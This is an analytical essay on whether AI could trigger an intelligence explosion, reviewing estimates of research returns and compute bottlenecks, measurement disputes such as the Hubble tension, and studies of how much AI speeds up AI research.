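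They then estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When they treated compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace compute fairly easily. Small experiments may not reveal what works at full scale, so they also tried using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input. The elasticity was then −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

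The same records support opposite conclusions about whether compute replaces labour, depending on whether we use the price of a unit of compute or the price of an experiment. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and when buyers spend a larger share of their money on something that has become cheaper, they are using it to replace other things. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. When buyers spend a larger share on something that has become more expensive, they have presumably not found a replacement for it.

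Neither estimate is very solid. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, so the version that depends on it could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if it had stayed constant, but there isn't enough public information to establish that it did.

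The more optimistic estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. Another method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is about one standard error below 1, while the original estimate was above 1.

An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of an elasticity of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour have equal weight, the same formula gives a limit of 20 times at an elasticity of 0.81 and only 2 times at 0.5. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether ten years of progress could fit into six months, a 20-fold speed-up that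 an elasticity of 0.5 would rule out but 0.83 would not.

Over the field's history, the ratio of compute to labour has varied by orders of magnitude and no hard bottleneck has appeared, which is one argument that the elasticity is not very low. In the discussion under the essay, Davidson called this argument "pretty compelling" against a simple model in which compute is the input, but less powerful if the input is near-frontier experiments. The compute needed for each of these experiments has grown as fast as companies' supply of chips, so the number of experiments has varied far less.

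### Software that needs bigger computers

Some software improvements work only because compute has grown. Researchers usually estimate software progress as the improvement in AI that they can't explain by extra training compute. This assumes that capability is algorithmic efficiency times compute, *A* × *T*. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*. In that case, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

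Suppose compute is 100 and algorithmic efficiency rises from 10 to 50. Under both formulas, capability rises from 1,000 to 5,000. If compute then stays at 100 and efficiency rises to 1,000, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the alternative gives only 10,000 and allows no further progress until compute grows. A history in which compute always stayed ahead of algorithms would fit both formulas perfectly, even though the formulas predict very different intelligence explosions.

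Experiments can separate the effects of algorithms and compute in a way the historical record can't, because anyone can train a model with new algorithms on a small amount of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that work at any scale. That is growth of 0.09 a year instead of 1.1. If only the gains that work at any scale were possible with fixed compute, r would be far below 1.

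In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson adds that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and test. Together, the two findings are good evidence that the usual formula overstates how much software could have improved without more chips.

They are weaker evidence about what researchers would find if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson suggests that each increase in compute gave researchers a new set of easy improvements to find, which would bias r upwards. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expecting bigger computers had good reason to look for algorithms suited to them. With compute fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Retraining old models can't test this, because it only compares algorithms that someone has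 already found.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

Three papers from this autumn combine such figures in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute. They put the return to research at about 1, with software efficiency and research input both tripling every year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

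By one estimate, each extra point a model scores has so far sped up AI research by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineers don't speed up every part of research.

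But 9% is an average over a period when the gains were growing. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 20% faster and the last eight then multiplied their speed by 3.3. The total would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have made engineers 16% faster, which is just above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence against it at the end. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

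Crossing the threshold might also produce only a spurt of progress. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but can't improve the other, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at work where results come more slowly and are harder to check.

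Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the single r with one for efficiency (how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already perform) and one for capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform). Both have to be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips must be spread across more and more tasks, and there are never enough AI researchers.

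Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, whose inputs were drawn at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges and on the model, which leaves out the compute needed for experiments and in which AI never takes over research completely.

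The efficiency figure depends heavily on judgement. It is 1.07, which is software growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and Gundlach's 0.09. Using any of the first three alone would put the efficiency figure above 1, and using Gundlach's alone would put it at 0.1. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the 1.17, which comes from the falling price of running AI, because the number of AI researchers depends on running costs, not training costs. Dividing instead by Ho and Whitfill's 1.15, which counts compute as well as staff, would lower the efficiency figure to 0.80.

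The capability figure is further from the threshold, but its evidence has other weaknesses. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI is taking over research tasks by combining METR's time horizon with an estimate of how much research time goes into tasks of each length. The long tasks matter most in that second estimate, and the figures for them come from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. METR designed those tasks as tests, and they may differ from research inside an AI company.

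Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each possible bottleneck instead of making a single forecast:

- **Diminishing returns:** They think these would probably not prevent an explosion, but they rely on the paper counts for this.
- **Compute:** They call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.
- **Data:** The supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace. AI can generate its own training data where it can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and coding, but perhaps not in fields such as biology.
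- **Tasks that are hard to automate:** Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them, but there are no data on which tasks these are or how much they would slow research.
- **Time:** Training can take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

They correctly conclude that the evidence fits a coherent route to an explosion, but it also fits a route to a slowdown.

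The three papers are also less independent than they look. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli uses the same 2024 estimate of progress in language models as Cunningham and colleagues, and both papers rely on staff counts from a handful of companies. Whitfill and Wu helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the 2024 estimate is wrong, several of these results are wrong together, as with the extinctions on different continents.

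### What each side can claim

People who expect an explosion can point out that most central estimates of r that leave out a compute limit are close to 1 or above it. Several known omissions would raise them further. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and none properly counts how much better a very capable researcher is than many mediocre ones. The condition for an explosion also only has to hold once AI does most of the research, and each new model seems to contribute more than the last.

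Sceptics can reply that these estimates come from years when compute more than tripled annually, and that an explosion would have to happen without that growth. Every correction for fixed compute lowers r, often to well below 1. AI companies also know best what limits their research, and they choose to spend about two thirds of their research money on compute.

On the evidence so far, the sceptics have the better argument about research up to 2024, but it is much less clear that their argument applies to research done by AIs. Companies chose their mix of people and chips when good researchers were scarce, and might have run their experiments quite differently with a million of them.

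### Which gaps could the companies fill?

The companies' own records contain some of the missing information, such as how many of their staff do research, how they divide their compute, and how efficient their newest models are. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Anthropic has sorted its work on models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Filling these ordinary gaps in the data would help a good deal. In Tadepalli's model, knowing just the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

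Even complete records would not separate the effect of staff from the effect of chips if both kept rising together at every company. Separating them would require a period in which one grew much faster than the other, or an experiment that randomly gave some researchers more compute. Comparing four companies is a poor substitute because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so a company that does little research of its own can still use what the others find.

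Present data can't show how research would go with a thousand times as much labour. Economists developed the Jones model for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. With infinitely many researchers, the model implies infinite progress immediately, which is impossible because some experiments have to finish before others can start. The model must therefore fail somewhere between these two cases, and two people who agreed on every number up to 2026 could still disagree about where.

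## What happens when a measurement depends on the theory in dispute?

It is hard even to agree on the numbers when producing them takes a theory that one side rejects.

### Harmless and troublesome assumptions

Every instrument relies on some theory. A doctor who reads a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands steadily as it warms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that if such an assumption were false, the reading would be worthless even if the doctor had never thought about it. But two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis agree on how mercury behaves, so they can both accept the reading.

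People can share a measurement while disagreeing about what it measures. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley thought burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to think they combined with oxygen. Both tested gases by mixing them with nitric oxide over water and noting how far the water level changed. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston and Lavoisier as a measure of oxygen, but they reported the same water levels.

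An experiment can also assume the theory it tests. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on drops of oil. This was harmless because he could still have found charges that were not multiples of any one number, which would have proved him wrong. An assumption causes trouble if it guarantees the result, or if one side rejects it and nobody has another way to measure the same quantity.

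### Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general relativity predicts. He hung large aluminium cylinders at two distant sites and looked for tiny vibrations at both sites at the same moment. The signals were far stronger than theorists expected. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing.

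The sociologist Harry Collins argued that these failures could not settle the matter by themselves. A good detector is one that finds gravitational waves if they are there, but physicists needed a good detector to know whether waves of that strength were there. Weber's supporters could therefore conclude that the other detectors were faulty, while his critics could conclude that his was. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic 2017) summarizes his view as being that calibration alone can't break the circle, and that scientists escape it through an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experiment. The problem doesn't arise for every device. People can check a laser by seeing whether it burns the target, and *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* (Feiten) lists a type of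 laser as Collins's example of normal science.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good evidence against Weber. They calibrated their detectors by giving the cylinders small electrostatic pushes of known size and checking whether the pushes showed up in the output. This works whether or not any gravitational waves are arriving. The critics' method of analysis detected these pushes better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, so the critics tried his analysis on their own data and still found no gravitational waves.

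Weber also made a mistake that was obvious without any theory of gravity. He reported that his detector and another group's had picked up signals at the same moments, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two sets of data were actually four hours apart. His method had evidently found coincidences where there could be none. According to Nautilus, physicists agreed by 1975 that the claim was unsubstantiated.

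Collins notes on his Cardiff University page that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrostatic calibration. This is true, since the calibration assumes that a cylinder responds to an electric push in much the same way as to a gravitational wave. But that assumption was much less controversial than the existence of Weber's waves, and Weber accepted it. Franklin therefore seems to have the better account of this case, although Collins is right that no calibration can force a determined opponent to give up. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, and the waves were far weaker than those Weber claimed to have found.

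### How 50 and 100 became 72

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding today. A value of 70 means galaxies recede 70 km/s faster for every additional megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) of distance. Astronomers can easily measure a galaxy's speed from the shift in its light, but its distance is much harder to measure.

The earliest estimates of the Hubble constant were around 500, according to *The Hubble tension* (Cai and Wang, 2026). That would have made the universe about two billion years old, younger than geologists thought the Earth was. By the 1970s, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann were defending values near 50, while Gérard de Vaucouleurs defended values near 100.

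One source of error was that astronomers see only the brightest of the distant galaxies. Suppose a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at 7,000 km/s, which gives a Hubble constant of 70. If the galaxy is 1.5 times as luminous as astronomers assume, it will seem only 82 megaparsecs away, and they will calculate a Hubble constant of 86. Dust, blurred images and differences in the chemical composition of stars also caused errors. *Status Report on the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP)* (Freedman, Madore and colleagues, 2024) says that for 70 years such problems made it virtually impossible to measure the constant from the ground to better than a factor of two.

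Electronic detectors and the Hubble Space Telescope removed much of the difficulty. In 2001, a team led by Wendy Freedman published a value of 72 ± 8, well away from both 50 and 100. The two camps had disagreed mainly about how to correct the same kinds of observations, so both could accept a sharper telescope's observations without first agreeing on a theory of the early universe.

### Why the early universe gives a lower value

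The values in dispute today differ by about 9%. The higher one comes from the distance ladder, in which astronomers use nearby distances to work out more distant ones, starting with those they can get from geometry. In the galaxy NGC 4258, for example, clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole, and comparing their speed with their apparent motion across the sky gives the distance. Astronomers use these first distances to work out the true brightness of certain stars, such as the brightest red giants and Cepheids, whose brightness rises and falls in a regular cycle. They then use those stars to find the distances to galaxies where a type Ia supernova has exploded, which gives the true brightness of such supernovae. Type Ia supernovae are visible far enough away to measure the expansion.

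Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined many versions of this method. Before calculating anything, the group voted on which kinds of evidence to rely on. They got 73.50 ± 0.81.

The lower value comes mainly from the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Before then, sound waves travelled through the hot gas that filled space. The distance they covered, called the sound horizon, set the typical size of the warm and cool patches in this light. Telescopes measure how large the patches look, but their true size, now just under 150 megaparsecs, comes from theory.

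The calculation is like using how tall someone looks to judge how far away they are. Someone shorter than you assume is also closer than you estimate. Likewise, if the sound horizon was shorter than the theory implies, the patches are closer and the universe is expanding faster. A sound horizon about 8.5% shorter would close the gap, if nothing else in the theory changed.

The theory in dispute here is the standard cosmological model, in which most of the universe is cold dark matter and a dark energy of constant density. Under this model, combined data from three telescopes that observe the cosmic microwave background give a Hubble constant of 67.24 ± 0.35 km/s/Mpc. The spacing of galaxies, combined with the amounts of light elements formed in the Big Bang, gives 68.51 ± 0.58. But *Hubble tension* (2026), a review of theoretical explanations, notes that estimates from galaxy spacing also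 use the sound horizon, the distance sound waves travelled in the early universe, as their ruler. Their agreement with the microwave background is therefore weak evidence that the ruler is the right length.

The difference between 73.50 and 67.24 is 7.1 times the combined standard error, so it isn't chance. Someone who thinks the standard model is incomplete can deny that 67.24 is a measurement, because deriving it assumes the model. But the argument isn't circular, because the model and the microwave data together predict a value that the distance ladder could have confirmed.

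The distance ladder hardly depends on the cosmological model. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (Efstathiou, 2026) compares the luminosity of supernovae instead of the Hubble constant, because astronomers can calibrate supernovae without assuming any cosmology. To match the microwave background, the supernovae would have to be about 23% more luminous than the ladder implies. So the conflict is real, and either the ladder or the model contains a false assumption.

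### What each side suspects

Casertano and colleagues think the gap may point to new physics, since explaining it otherwise would take several independent errors that nobody has noticed. One proposal is that an extra form of energy made the early universe expand faster, which would have shortened the sound horizon. But Pantos and Perivolaropoulos (2026) report in *Dissecting the Hubble tension* that such models typically fail to close the whole gap and often worsen a separate mismatch over how clumped matter is. Cai and Wang conclude that changing the model of only the early universe or only the late universe does not resolve the gap. That is a reason to suspect the ladder, though physicists may not have thought of the right change yet.

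Freedman and colleagues suspect that the distance ladder is in error. Using red giants, they got a Hubble constant of 70.39, with a combined error of about 1.9, which they consider consistent with the standard model. Their result is also only about 1.5 standard errors below Casertano and colleagues' value, so it does little to decide between that value and the standard model's. Efstathiou writes that there is not yet a consensus on the ladder. Freedman's group reports systematic differences between distances measured with Cepheids and with other stars, and Casertano's group disputes them.

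Efstathiou also questions the small error that Casertano and colleagues quote. Using only the best Cepheid distances gave about 75.2, and the difference of 1.7 from their value is more than twice their error. This is a good reason to think the error is too small, but it gives little support for a true value near 67, because the Cepheid-only result is even further from 67 than theirs.

The choice of supernovae matters too. *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (Li, Di Valentino and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of all 35 supernovae with red giant distances, which gave values of 72.1 to 73.3. Using only some of those supernovae could closely reproduce lower values. For the challenge, 22 people used the same software but chose their own galaxies and settings, and they submitted 26 analyses. The results had a standard deviation of 7.38, about 3.4 times the error a typical participant quoted. Many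 participants were trainees, so experts probably don't understate their errors by that much. But a quoted error evidently may not cover the effects of the analyst's own choices, as in the experiments that gave many teams the same data on immigration or blue tits.

Astronomers can also test for specific suspected errors. *How Robust is the Cosmic Distance with Tip of Red Giant Branch* (2026) notes that galaxies with Cepheids contain mostly young stars, whereas 20–30% of the galaxies in the distant sample are types that usually contain older stars. If a supernova's brightness depends on the age of the stars around it, this mismatch would make the ladder's value too high. Astronomers could check whether the age difference is real by dating the stars in both samples, without relying on a theory of the early universe.

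### A satellite that sinks looks like cooling

Climate scientists had a similar dispute over satellite temperatures and narrowed it considerably. Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air. The intensity of these microwaves depends on the air's temperature. In the 1990s, the series that John Christy and Roy Spencer produced at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) showed little or no warming in the lower atmosphere. Thermometers showed warming at the surface, and climate models predicted even more warming higher up, so either the models or the satellite series had to be wrong.

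In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found that the series didn't account for the satellites gradually sinking as thin air slowed them down. The UAH team calculated the temperature of the lower atmosphere by comparing each satellite's slanted views with its downward ones, and sinking changed the two differently, which looked like cooling. Correcting for this raised the trend by about 0.12°C per decade. The UAH team included an adjustment for orbital decay in its next version (Christy 2003), along with other corrections that partly offset it. The orbital correction didn't depend on the theory in dispute, because people with opposite views on global warming can agree on how high a satellite is.

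The time of day at which the satellites passed over a given place also drifted. If a satellite passes over a town at two in the afternoon one year and at five a few years later, the town will seem to have cooled. In 2005, Wentz and Carl Mears, of the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found an algebraic error in the UAH analysis. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against global warming, fixing the error brought the UAH trend to 0.12°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in RSS's own series. A post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate declared the discrepancy mostly resolved in the models' favour, though the post's author had co-written one of the papers it relied on.

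Much of the remaining gap came from the correction for time of day. Skeptical Science explains that RSS calculated this correction with a climate model, while UAH compared three satellites that were in orbit together. Someone who distrusts climate models therefore has some reason to distrust the RSS series, but not a very strong one, because the correction uses the model's difference between day and night, which a model could get right while being wrong about the effect of carbon dioxide.

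Christy and Spencer often used weather balloon records as an independent check. But most other analysts did not take those records at face value, as Elisabeth Lloyd recounts in *The debates about satellite MSU data and climate models*. Balloon instruments had changed over the years, and sunlight warmed their sensors. Agreement with a second method is weaker evidence when that method may have serious errors of its own.

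### Methods with unrelated errors

Matarese and McCoy, in *When “Replicability” is More than Just “Reliability”*, use the Hubble constant to show that a different method can reveal a systematic error that repeating the same method misses, provided the two methods do not share the error.

Casertano and colleagues found that leaving out either Cepheids or red giants hardly changed their result, which is good evidence that neither kind of star is responsible for the gap. But as Li and colleagues point out, both methods rely on essentially the same nearby distances and supernovae, so their agreement can't rule out an error in those. A stronger test replaced the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies. This changed the Hubble constant by less than 0.1, though it doubled the uncertainty. Efstathiou's figure for the shared error in the nearby distances corresponds to about 0.7 in the Hubble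 constant. Measuring more galaxies can't reduce that error, but it would have to be about nine times larger to explain the gap.

A different method avoids the ladder. When a galaxy lies in front of a quasar, an extremely bright, distant light source, its gravity can bend the light into several images. The light forming each image takes a different path, so when the quasar flickers, one image flickers days or weeks before another. The delay gives an absolute distance. Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) used 11 such quasars in *TDCOSMO 2026* and got 71.1, with an error of about 2.4. They finished the analysis before revealing the result to themselves on 23 September, and published it unchanged.

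This method has an identification problem of its own. An even sheet of mass in front of the quasar would change the inferred Hubble constant without changing how the images look, so no image, however sharp, could reveal it. Birrer and colleagues therefore also measured how fast stars move inside the lensing galaxies, which depends on how much mass is there, and estimated the mass along the line of sight by counting galaxies.

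The main estimates depend on different things:

| Estimate | Hubble constant | Nearby distances | Supernovae | Theory of the early universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casertano and colleagues | 73.50 ± 0.81 | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Freedman and colleagues | 70.39 ± 1.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birrer and colleagues | 71.1 ± 2.4 | No | Only for the density of matter | No |
| Microwave background | 67.24 ± 0.35 | No | No | Yes |
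| Galaxy spacing and light elements | 68.51 ± 0.58 | No | No | Yes |

The lensing result favours 73.50 over 67.24 by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. Combined with two other methods that avoid the ladder, it differs from the Planck satellite's value by 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 140 tries. This is fairly good evidence that the ladder is not the whole problem, but it is much weaker than the difference of 7.1 standard errors found when the ladder is included.

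Birrer and colleagues still assume that the universe has expanded as the standard model says since the light left the quasars. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos looked for the effect of such assumptions in 88 measurements that do not use the sound horizon. Among those that also avoid the ladder and the microwave background, measurements that assumed the standard expansion history averaged 67.61, compared with 71.03 for the rest. The assumption may therefore be lowering some supposedly independent values. But the difference is only 2.9 standard errors and depends on how one sorts the measurements.

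*Astronomers Use a Neutron Star Merger to Measure Cosmic Expansion* (Williams, 2026) describes another method, which combines gravitational waves with telescope observations of two colliding neutron stars. The strength of the waves gives the distance directly, so the method relies on general relativity but not on Cepheids, supernovae or the sound horizon.

Birrer and colleagues expect new observations to reduce the lensing error to 1.5%, or about 1.1. A result near either 67 or 73.5 would then be strong evidence against the other value. A result of 70.4, about halfway between them, would be about three standard errors from both, and each side would have to look for a mistake in its own work.

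## How much is AI speeding up AI research, and why do the measurements disagree?

Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a laboratory's work, ranged from 1.04 to 4 in studies published in early 2026. Unlike conflicting estimates of the Hubble constant, these estimates measure different things. Some concern single programming tasks, some concern everything a researcher does, and others concern how fast a company's AI improves. Only the last kind bears directly on takeoff, so applying the others to takeoff requires an assumption.

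### Timing programmers with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid the confounding that affects company records. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

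Those tools are long out of date. In August 2025 METR, which had run the trial, began another with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Someone who needs 18% less time works about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.82), so people usually quote the result as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

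METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By late 2025, many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose nine of a programmer's ten tasks each take 2 hours with AI and 2.2 hours without, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI makes the programmer about twice as fast over all ten tasks, but only 1.1 times as fast if the trial omits the tenth.

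The earlier trial had the same selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, so the slowdown might not apply to the programmers' work as a whole. But selection can't explain why they misjudged AI's effect on the tasks they did submit by about 40 percentage points, and that error is the best reason to distrust self-reports.

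Even a trial that included every task could overstate how much AI helps. If the 20-hour task, which takes two hours with AI, was worth only three hours of anyone's time, nobody would have done it by hand. The trial would count 18 hours saved, but AI would have added only three hours' worth of work. Estimating the pace of AI progress from a trial also requires assuming that people maintaining familiar open-source software resemble researchers at an AI company, and knowing how much of research is programming.

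### Asking people how much faster they are

A survey can cover the whole job. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things like interactive dashboards, which would have taken a long time to build by hand but add little value.

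Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

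The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic did not publish the question.

The wording matters a great deal, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. "Four times as productive" could mean any of these:

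- **Serial labour acceleration:** The company would do equally well without AI if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** The company would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less, because extra people don't help as much as faster ones.
- **Current work acceleration:** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This includes work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.
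- **Share of work:** AI does three quarters of the work, by some count such as lines of code.

Greenblatt guessed in April, with low confidence, that the serial labour acceleration was about 1.55. The AI Futures Project later cited a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for all the labour in AI research. Neither figure contradicts the survey if the staff were thinking about their current work. An expert's estimate has the advantage that the expert knows which quantity it refers to, but it is still a judgement.

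Anthropic also relies on self-reports to assess its own models. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model already had top scores on most of the company's tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace junior researchers. In April it asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

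### Counting code

Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under several standard economic models, this implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers, though Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree.

As a simple example, suppose code and all other work matter equally, so that doubling either one multiplies a researcher's output by √2. Eight times as much code with everything else unchanged then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

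The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up research. AI could write 90% of a company's code without making the company anywhere near ten times as fast, because people still have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and check the results.

### Converting to a common unit

Greenblatt's essay gives a rough formula for how much AI progress would speed up if people worked faster. If everyone at a company worked *x* times as fast with the same chips, research would go about *x*^0.55 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to bigger training runs, so overall progress would go ⅔*x*^0.55 + ⅓ times as fast. If everyone worked four times as fast, overall progress would go about 1.76 times as fast.

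The table applies this formula to each estimate, as if each one measured the speed of all research labour:

| Estimate | What it measures | Reported uplift | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | Time spent on submitted programming tasks | 1.04–1.2 | 1.01–1.07 |
| METR's survey | Value of work, by workers' own account | 1.4–2 | 1.14–1.31 |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | All labour in AI research | 1.7 | 1.23 |
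| Kwa | Researchers' output, inferred from code | above 2 | above 1.31 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Own productivity, question unpublished | about 4 | 1.76 |

The conversion shrinks the disagreement considerably. The estimates also describe different people at different times, and the second trial probably understates uplift while the surveys probably overstate it. I therefore expect the true uplift for early 2026 to lie between the lowest and highest estimates in the table, but it could be almost anywhere in that range.

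People disagree about the exponent, which measures how far faster researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips. The companies' records up to 2024 weren't enough to establish its value. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and an uplift of 4 would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.34 or 2.09. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40. Under Greenblatt's formula it would take about 5, and Greenblatt interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8. To get 40 from Greenblatt's formula, the exponent would have to be about 0.25. So even people who accept the same survey can disagree about whether AI is close to doubling the pace of progress.

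### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the AI itself improves avoids the need for the exponent. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They used internal data on tests, compute and staffing, along with about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

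As with the Hubble constant, the statistical interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

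A faster rise in the index doesn't show that AI caused it. In April, Anthropic had already found that its index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. After interviewing the people responsible, it attributed the gains to human research. METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

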